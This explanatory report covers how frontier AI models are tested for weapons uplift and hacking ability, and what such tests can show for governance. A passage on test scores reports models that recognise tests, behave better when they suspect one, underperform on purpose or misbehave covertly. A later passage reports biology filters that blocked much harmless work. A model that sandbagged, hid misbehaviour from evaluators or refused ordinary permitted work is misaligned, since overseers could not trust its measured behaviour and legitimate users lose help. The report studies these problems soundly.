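The most obvious precaution is to disconnect the test from the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy. This makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools, so testers will sometimes have good reason to stay connected. They then need rules about who may approve the connection, who watches the model while it runs, who can stop it, and how soon they must warn any outsider it attacks, such as the maintainer in July, who had not agreed to take part in a government experiment.

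## How is a model's ability to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons tested?

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability by having it break into a practice network, but they cannot test its help with weapons by having someone build one. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and no ethics committee would approve such a study. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) accept in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the tests will therefore always be somewhat artificial, though researchers can make them less so. Testers examine parts of the work, or harmless imitations of it, and infer the rest. This inference can be wrong because someone who answers questions about viruses very well may be incompetent in a laboratory.

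### Questions, troubleshooting and expert judgement

Question sets such as DualChem in chemistry and LAB-Bench in biology test mainly knowledge. Troubleshooting tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, are closer to practical work. That test describes laboratory problems, often with images, and the model must pick out every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's original study beat 94 per cent of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. In the paper's own comparison, experts with internet access scored about 22 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent in April 2026, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the model's system card.

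These impressive scores were on questions written by an expert, who had already noticed what was going wrong and described it in the right terms. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to recognise a bad answer.

In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker with the model's help and judge how useful it was. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists gave a median of 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. When experts disagree that much about the same model, an average of a few scores is not very reliable.

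The specialists mostly used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden its abilities. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

The reviewers' comments may be more useful than their scores. The model presented optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Reviewers who knew the subject tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. The same model may therefore be much more dangerous when a trained scientist uses it than when a beginner does.

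Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

Anthropic tests for the second with a defensive exercise. It paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams included a specialist in plant disease. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team attempted it without the model, so this was not tested.

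Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but asks what score would have reached it. This is a fair complaint, because a company should set its pass mark before the test.

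### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, organisers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. If the volunteers chose their own group, the most skilled might all choose the one with the model, and their skill would look like the model's effect.

One group gets the model and the internet, while a control group gets only the internet, because an attacker without a chatbot would still have search engines and textbooks. The organisers decide in advance what counts as success so that they can't try a dozen measures and report whichever one improved. Whoever marks the work should not know which group it came from.

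Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task. Of the 50 without a model, 4 succeed, and of the 50 with one, 8 succeed. The success rate has doubled, from 8 to 16 per cent, a difference of 8 percentage points. Chance could easily have moved that number, and the standard error gives an idea of how far:

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 50 + 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points

An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or nearly 13 points, on either side of the result, from about minus 5 to plus 21. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true difference.

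The best single estimate from this result is a gain of 8 percentage points, but the true effect could be zero, slightly negative, or as large as 15 or 20 points. An official therefore cannot conclude either that the model doubles a novice's chances or that it is safe. She can fairly dismiss the idea that the model turns most novices into competent technicians, because even a trial this small would almost certainly have detected an effect that large.

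The trial was too small to answer the question reliably. If a model raised the success rate from 8 to 16 per cent, a trial with 50 people in each group would detect the increase only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 250 people in each group.

Her decision should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. A best guess of 8 points may be enough to justify a filter that occasionally frustrates a biology student, but it is a much weaker reason to withdraw a model that hospitals use every day. She also needs information that uplift trials don't provide, such as how many people would attempt an attack and whether they could get the materials.

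### What the largest trials found

Three trials published in 2026 are large or long enough to deserve close attention. The first took place in a laboratory, the second used computer-based problems, and in the third, participants wrote plans for imaginary attacks.

| Trial | Participants and time | Who marked the work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | Staff who did not know the groups | 5.2% finished the main tasks with models, 6.6% without |
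| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Mostly fixed answer keys | Accuracy of just over 17% with models, about 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, one or two days | Experts who did not know the groups | Clear uplift for radiological plans only |

The laboratory trial, in the summer of 2025, used harmless materials to imitate some of the steps in making a virus. Participants had to work out the methods and choose the supplies themselves. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The interval for the difference between the two rates runs from roughly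 minus 9 to plus 6 percentage points.

Hong and colleagues expected 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the model group to succeed. Because hardly anyone succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the model group, 69 per cent managed to grow cells, against 55 per cent of the control group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the researchers devised that analysis after the trial, it is weak evidence by itself but a good reason to run another trial.

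Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People learning to handle cells probably benefit from watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Over the eight weeks, people who used the models became somewhat less confident in them, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

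In the computer-based study, participants did far better with models from the same period than without them. The reported figure of "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with models outscored the experts. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices sometimes lowered the models' performance.

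The design was less rigorous than the laboratory trial's, because ten of the participants alternated between having a model and not having one instead of being randomly assigned. In the one test where models gave no advantage, everyone received the key published paper beforehand. Zhang and colleagues think this turned the task from finding the literature into interpreting it. If so, models may have helped novices elsewhere in good part by finding the right source.

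The planning study, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested one unreleased model. One group planned an attack with the model and another without it. A third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. No group revised a plan without the model, so some of the second-day improvement may have come from the extra time. Gupta and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting an improvement only if it appeared in both comparisons, was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the marking scale.

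Only the radiological plans met this standard. But in all four fields, the experts rated some of the model's instructions as good as an expert's, with such instructions appearing in 19 to 69 per cent of plans. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without making a plan much better than one prepared with a search engine. Such a strict standard avoids false alarms but misses some real effects. The chemical plans came close to meeting it on practical matters such as avoiding detection. Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

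Companies also run smaller trials for their own release decisions. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, participants wrote a virology protocol. The average score was 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using the model as an agent, according to *RSP Evaluations*. People using the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures each, any one of which could presumably ruin the work in a real laboratory. The average with the earlier Opus 4.6 was 6.6.

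Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person biological trial that compared the company's new open-weight model with one that anyone could already download. The comparison is sensible because it measures what the new release adds. The difference was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the others. Reflection used the trial in its decision to release Beam, but a trial that small can detect only a very large effect, so it should have counted for little.

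### Tests that need classified knowledge

Companies can run most of these biological tests themselves because most of biology is public, but the correct answers to a test on nuclear weapons are secret. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the start, even if a private citizen works it out alone. A company therefore cannot keep its own answer key, and staff without a security clearance cannot tell whether a model's answer is right. Having a cleared expert mark the answers only partly solves the problem, because telling the company that an answer was correct would reveal the secret. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of the subject makes the work "challenging for a private company acting alone".

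Some biological and chemical tests also need secret information. Governments may know how old weapons programmes solved particular problems, or where a terrorist group got stuck, and a test based on public papers would miss both. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, CAISI and the national laboratories have been developing chemical and biological evaluations with classified data, building on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. This secrecy makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

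The best-documented nuclear work is by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Its staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment in 2024, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the NNSA and Anthropic had worked for over a year on how to use Claude safely in top secret settings. That month they announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones.

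FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier to flag concerning conversations without the agency revealing any secrets to the company. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be dangerous. The developers then created more than 300 artificial prompts, so they did not have to use customers' private conversations. The classifier sorted the prompts, and the NNSA checked the results. Anthropic learned which conversations worried the government, but the government did not have to explain the physics behind its worry.

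The NNSA presumably listed only the signs it was willing to share, so the classifier may miss subjects that were too secret to mention.

In preliminary tests the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time. This figure measures how well it sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help a weapons programme. It is also a poor guide to the number of false alarms in ordinary use, where almost everyone is harmless. If 100 of a million nuclear conversations were dangerous, and the classifier was wrong about 4 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless ones, it would catch 96 dangerous conversations and flag about 40,000 harmless ones, many of them presumably from students and engineers. The real error rates may be very different, and Anthropic reports that early data from real conversations suggest the classifier works well. It plans to share its approach with other companies through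 an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Like other filters, the classifier does not prevent misuse of open-weight models.

### Acting on inconclusive results

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, the lower of the company's two thresholds. It treats the model as if it has, and applies filters, access controls and protection against theft. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help a well-resourced attacker.

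The argument for this sort of caution is that a missed danger could kill thousands of people, whereas a needless filter delays some researchers by an afternoon. Trials are also slow and usually too small to give a statistically significant result, so a government that waits for one may wait through several generations of models. The laboratory trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. According to the paper, they should not be used as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

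In the computer-based study, nearly 90 per cent of the novices with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

Some evidence comes from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The announcement is a company's account of its own customers, and "could support" also describes much legitimate biology. But it provides some evidence about trained scientists, and trials with novices provide very little.

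Sceptics reply that written tests exaggerate the practical danger, and the trials support them. With models from the same period, novices did much better at on-screen tasks but showed no clear gain in the main laboratory tasks. In the planning study, expert-level instructions were also much more common than a measurable improvement. An earlier RAND study, summarised by Gupta and colleagues, gave 15 teams either internet access alone or internet access and a language model. The two groups' plans for a biological attack did not differ significantly in how workable they were, but the study used models from 2023.

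Precaution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced its blocks on biology questions by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too much harmless work. Until then, the filters had presumably hindered many people with ordinary scientific questions. Anthropic continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can do good or harm.

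Assuming that a model is dangerous also gives a company less reason to test whether it is. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that the assessment concentrates on whether models can replace or speed up experts, because Anthropic already assumes that they can help people with basic training. Anthropic also states that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would probably not change its assessment. Skipping these trials saves money but leaves less evidence about whether the original assumption was right.

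The sceptics are right that a high virology score is poor evidence that a beginner could make a weapon. But the laboratory trial doesn't prove that the models are safe, because it could not exclude a more than twofold increase in success, and the models have improved since. Weak evidence can justify a filter, because a company can loosen it if it proves excessive, as Anthropic did in August. A developer can't recall published weights, so it should have much better evidence than a 20-person trial before releasing them.

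## What can a capability test show about a governance gap?

People often start from a test result when they argue for a new law or regulator, even though either is much harder to undo than a filter. For example, they may argue that the government should review models before release because a model broke into a practice network. That conclusion also depends on claims about attackers, victims and existing law, which nobody can check by testing the model.

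### From a score to a policy

An argument from a model's dangerous ability to a new rule needs six statements to be true.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Capability tests with strong elicitation and enough attempts |
| People who would misuse it can get it and pass its safeguards | Testers' attacks on the safeguards, records of stolen or resold accounts, and the time open-weight models take to catch up |
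| They have the other means they need | Intelligence and court cases on attackers' skills, money, materials and targets |
| Harm follows | Incident records, with an estimate of what would have happened without the model |
| No existing rule or body deals with it | A reading of the law, and a record of how officials have used their powers |
| The proposed measure would help | Results of similar measures, including their costs |

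A capability test provides direct evidence only about the top row. An uplift trial provides a little more because it involves people using the model, but the organisers give them access to it and the volunteers are not terrorists.

Separate evidence for each statement may still not be enough. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a chain of well-supported steps can still be poorly supported as a whole, because two studies can use the same words for different things. For example, testers might show that a model can take over a network once they have placed it inside, and police might show that criminals are buying access to "AI models". Both findings could be right, but the criminals may have a weaker model and no way into the network.

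Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the harm from a type of cyberattack into four numbers:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A hacking test gives some information about an attack's chance of success but almost none about how many groups will try it. Suppose 50 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a model doubles the chance of success, the harm rises to $20 million. If it also makes the attack easy enough for 500 groups, the harm rises to $200 million.

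Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate these effects for one scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success, no doubt partly because a probability cannot exceed one. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but the method makes people state their assumptions about attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. That harm depends partly on how a company releases the model, since the same model is more dangerous as a free download than when only fifty vetted security teams can use it.

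### What twenty failures can prove

Even the statement about ability is harder to test than it looks. Suppose that a model succeeds at an attack once in every 100 attempts on average, and that the attempts are independent. A tester runs it 20 times. It fails each time with probability 0.99, so the chance of 20 failures in a row is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent

The tester will therefore probably report that the model never succeeded. Attackers who make 100 attempts will have at least one success unless all 100 fail:

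1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, or 63 per cent

GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy typically cost $168 each. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

The tester does not know that the true rate is 1 per cent. She can, however, work out how high it could plausibly be, by finding the rate *p* at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

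(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At 95 per cent confidence, 20 failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 per cent, or one in seven. With ten failures in ten attempts, the rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Doctors have long faced the same problem with side effects that did not appear in a small trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions their shortcut, the "rule of three", which estimates the upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts, it gives 15 per cent.

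Twenty failures are also only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the model can succeed in 1 per cent of attempts or not at all. After the test, she should still put the chance that it has the ability at 45 per cent, because a model with the ability would fail all 20 times nearly as often as one without it.

A clean result can still be useful if the test is large enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 attempts without a success are enough to rule out a success rate of 1 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For very rare failures, no practical number of routine prompts is enough, and skilled testing is more efficient than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, testers would succeed 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent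 of the time against a safe one. If those testers fail once, that is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from a routine test for a one-in-a-thousand failure.

All these figures assume independent attempts. If the model gets stuck at the same obstacle every time, 20 runs are closer to one independent attempt than to 20. An attacker who gets stuck can try a different target.

### Scores that are too low or too high

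If testers make little effort to elicit a model's abilities, even a long run of failures is weak evidence that it lacks them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking". Testers sometimes restrict a model so that they can compare it fairly with older ones. AISI, for example, limits the number of tokens a model can use. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate how long a task they can complete, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

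Readers often cannot tell how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, found that only 21 per cent of papers on models capable of extended reasoning disclosed the reasoning mode used. About half of the abstracts generalised to a whole class of models, along the lines of "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning". A minister who reads only the abstract may mistake an old model's results on a low reasoning setting for what frontier models can do.

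Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. Pozniak and Sania warn that test questions can leak into the training data, so that the model remembers answers it could not have worked out. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that a model may also find the answer key online during the test, so its score partly measures its skill at web research. Practice tasks may also be easier than real ones, as in the hacking ranges with no defenders.

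The way testers count attempts matters too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts on the company's own practice networks and records whether any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in ten will pass such a test 81 per cent of the time. That is a fair way to measure the danger from an attacker who can keep trying, but a general who reads it as a measure of reliability will greatly overestimate how often the model succeeds.

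A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. It might behave unusually well, underperform on purpose or exploit the artificial setting. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study whose co-authors include AISI staff, measured how well 12 models could tell which records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the newest closed model from each company did best. The study did not measure how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

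There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent when it did not. This is only a correlation, because the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. *The Evaluation Differential* describes stronger evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Both findings concern behaviour, so they cast more doubt on a claim that a model is well behaved than on a claim that it can write a working attack.

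Errors that make a capability score too low do not cancel out errors that make it too high, because they matter most for different decisions. Scores that are too low are the main concern when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and scores that are too high when deciding whether to rely on it in a war.

### What real attacks add

Incident reports can show whether attackers get hold of models, use them and do damage, which a capability test cannot, but they arrive late. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws on 3 November 2026, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. AISI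 had shown in April that a model could take over a small network, so a government that waited for incident reports would have lost about seven months.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers in the November warning were using software designed for authorised security testing, most prominently a program called Artex. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell other people's access to commercial models.

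The centre thought nearly all these attacks were preventable, so its warning is a stronger argument for better basic security than for reviewing the most advanced models. An attacker with last year's model can use a forgotten password as easily as one with the newest model. But many organisations that could prevent these attacks have neglected basic security for years, and attackers who can operate more cheaply and persistently can do them a lot of harm without new techniques.

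The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the FBI did not name the agencies attacked or the groups responsible. CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

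Without counts from before and after, it is hard to say how many of these attacks would have happened anyway, or which models made a difference. Investigators also count only the attacks they notice. One sign on the FBI's list is the word "artex" in the text a program uses to identify itself, and a careful attacker would change that. The British centre said current tools are noisy and easy to detect but future ones may not be. The known incidents may therefore overrepresent clumsy attackers.

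### Did Mythos justify government review before release?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House might create a process for releasing models like Anthropic's Mythos only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the White House backed away from the idea within 48 hours. In a policy memo published that spring, Rosen and Covino wrote that Mythos had "sharpened the case for government action".

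The evidence of Mythos Preview's hacking ability was good. AISI had tested the model directly, and Epoch AI later combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The main uncertainty, as AISI acknowledged, was whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Access is a more awkward point for supporters of review, because Anthropic had already withheld the model. They can reply that the next company might not, and that a country should not have to rely on the good sense of whoever trains the strongest model. That argument is sound, but it is about companies' incentives, and a hacking score is not evidence for it.

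There was little evidence of harm at the time. Sceptics pointed out that the public release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. That is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos at exploiting flaws. Attacks had increased by November, but many of the attackers used open models that a review of Mythos would not have covered.

The claim that no existing rule dealt with the problem was mostly right. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to require vetting, although CAISI and CISA already had the tools for voluntary vetting. This would leave a gap if companies stopped volunteering.

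The argument was weakest on whether review would work. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicted that compulsory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. His prediction needs evidence as much as Hassett's does. But no capability test can meet the standard of "proven safe", because a model that fails a task in all 20 attempts may still have a success rate of one in seven. A reviewer could show that a model is dangerous, or that several hundred serious attempts to make it do something dangerous had failed. A delay could also give software makers a few months to fix flaws before open-weight models caught up.

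The Mythos results therefore gave officials good reason to test such models early and warn the owners of vulnerable software. They were a much weaker reason to give officials the power to forbid a release, because justifying that power also requires evidence that the delay would prevent more harm than it caused, and nobody had much evidence of that in May.

### Does a good score justify military use?

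NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, though it also requires testing. Public rankings of these models rely heavily on general test scores, so agencies may be tempted to treat a high score as a reason to use a model for military work.

Reynolds distinguishes four things that such an argument can easily confuse: a model's answers on a benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work after people have reviewed it, and the consequences. In his example from law, companies advertised that the design of their research tools prevented invented answers, but a later study found invented material in the responses to more than 17 per cent of queries.

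Human review is often the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 5 per cent of its intelligence summaries, and a separate study finds that reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors. Multiplying the error rate by the share that reviewers miss suggests that only 1 per cent of summaries will reach a commander with a serious error. But the reviewers in that study may have been checking junior analysts' drafts with ample time. If they catch only 30 per cent of the model's more fluent mistakes during a war, 3.5 per cent of summaries will reach a commander with a serious error. The army's estimate would then be too low even though both studies were accurate, because it used a catch rate measured on different drafts and under different conditions.

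Military use also creates a danger that testing one product for one user will miss. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies who share a supplier may all make the same mistake. If three allied headquarters ask the same model whether a convoy is hostile, their agreement is little better evidence than a single answer, although it will probably seem like three independent opinions.

A high score on a capability test justifies, at most, testing the model on the mission it would be used for. Even if the model passes that test, the agency running it may have nobody with the authority to switch it off.

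### When the developer reports the danger

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how good the model is. The claim may attract security customers and encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating for reasons like these. But developers also benefit from rating a model as safe, because they can sell it sooner, so it would be a mistake to disbelieve only the alarming reports.

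Evidence that Anthropic did not produce is a better guide. AISI's tests support Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to carry out attacks, although AISI could test the withheld model only because Anthropic gave it access. The evidence on finding new flaws is more mixed. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

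In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw "no evidence" that it did better than the tools the project had used before. Curl is an unusually hard case because other AI tools had already searched it, so the result does not show that the model would disappoint elsewhere. Epoch AI seems right to conclude that the improvement in exploiting flaws was large and real, while the improvement in finding them is harder to separate from the extra spending.

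Outsiders can repeat a hacking test, and anyone can check Kaur's arithmetic even though Kaur works for a security company. A company's judgement that a model is too dangerous to release is much harder to check, because it rests on guesses about who would use the model, what they would do with it and how quickly everyone else would fix their software. The company's interests deserve most suspicion when it makes that judgement, and so do those of an agency that would gain new powers if the company were right.

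## How do governments examine models before release?

In the United States, the NSA gained more than any other agency from the alarm over Mythos. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the NSA's director designate covered frontier models, but it gives no one the power to stop a company from releasing one. The American and British governments can review a model before release only if its developer consents. The European Union and China have binding rules, though Chinese officials mostly look for other dangers.

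### The order as a procedure

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model and suspects that it will be unusually good at hacking. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, a review would go roughly like this:

1. The company approaches the government, which it can do while the model is still under development.
2. The NSA measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
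3. The NSA director decides whether the result meets a classified threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
5. The company and officials choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to "other trusted partners", so the public release could be much later. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

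Thirty days is enough for some tests but far too short for others. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest practice network, but the laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks before anyone could analyse the results. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Theo Bearman, who points out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the time companies allow them. Bearman also wants clear expectations about what a company should do with the findings. The order sets no pass mark and does not require a company to fix anything, so a company could get alarming results and release its model anyway.

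Officials wrote the details into a separate framework, which they finished in August but had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies saw it at a White House meeting on 4 August, and Axios' *Scoop* describes what people briefed on the meeting remembered. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who did. The White House encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. That makes sense because an early version may behave quite differently from the product, but submitting late leaves less time to change anything.

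It is unclear how much of this has happened. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to the leading developers. He did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

### What a company can refuse

A company can refuse to take part in any of these steps but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, has pointed out. The NSA would need the company's help to test an unreleased model, so if a company stays away, its model will probably be designated only after release, when the NSA can buy access like anyone else. The designation carries no legal duties under the order, but customers and other agencies may well treat a designated model differently.

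The order also bars officials from reading its section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only how officials can use that section. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a less capable public version, to any foreign person. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) reports that he acted after learning that users could get around the models' safeguards. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by ending everyone's access. Commerce allowed some trusted partners back on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on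 30 June.

The government kept the public from using a model for over two weeks, although it had not completed any review under the new order. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, thinks the episode suggests that officials might pre-empt their own testing window. The episode may also make companies more willing to volunteer, for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the tests.

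### Why compulsory review probably needs Congress

A president can give orders to federal agencies but generally needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to give them to a private company. In the classic case, from 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wants to make companies submit their models therefore needs an existing law that allows it.

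In May, Ball and Frazier looked for a law that would let the US government force a company to hand over a commercial model for testing. The best candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic. One part of the act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Another offers incentives, such as loan guarantees, to produce critical materials. A third lets officials gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books and property, mainly to find weak points in military supply chains. None of the three fits that purpose. Ball and Frazier thought courts would be even less likely to accept the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act of 1934 as authority.

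President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in 2023 when he ordered developers to report on their testing. President Trump revoked that order before any court had ruled on it, so how far the Act reaches is not completely settled. A government lawyer could argue that test results are information about an industry, but it would be harder to argue that the model itself is.

Export controls have a firmer basis, because Congress has given the Commerce Department power over who may receive sensitive technology. But that power lets Commerce block a transfer, not require a test. Commerce could still offer to lift a ban in return for testing, and it did lift the June controls after what it called "progress" on safeguards. Such a deal is a poor substitute for a review, because a company has no published standard to meet. Anthropic complained that the government's action was overblown and had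 no basis in technical fact, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

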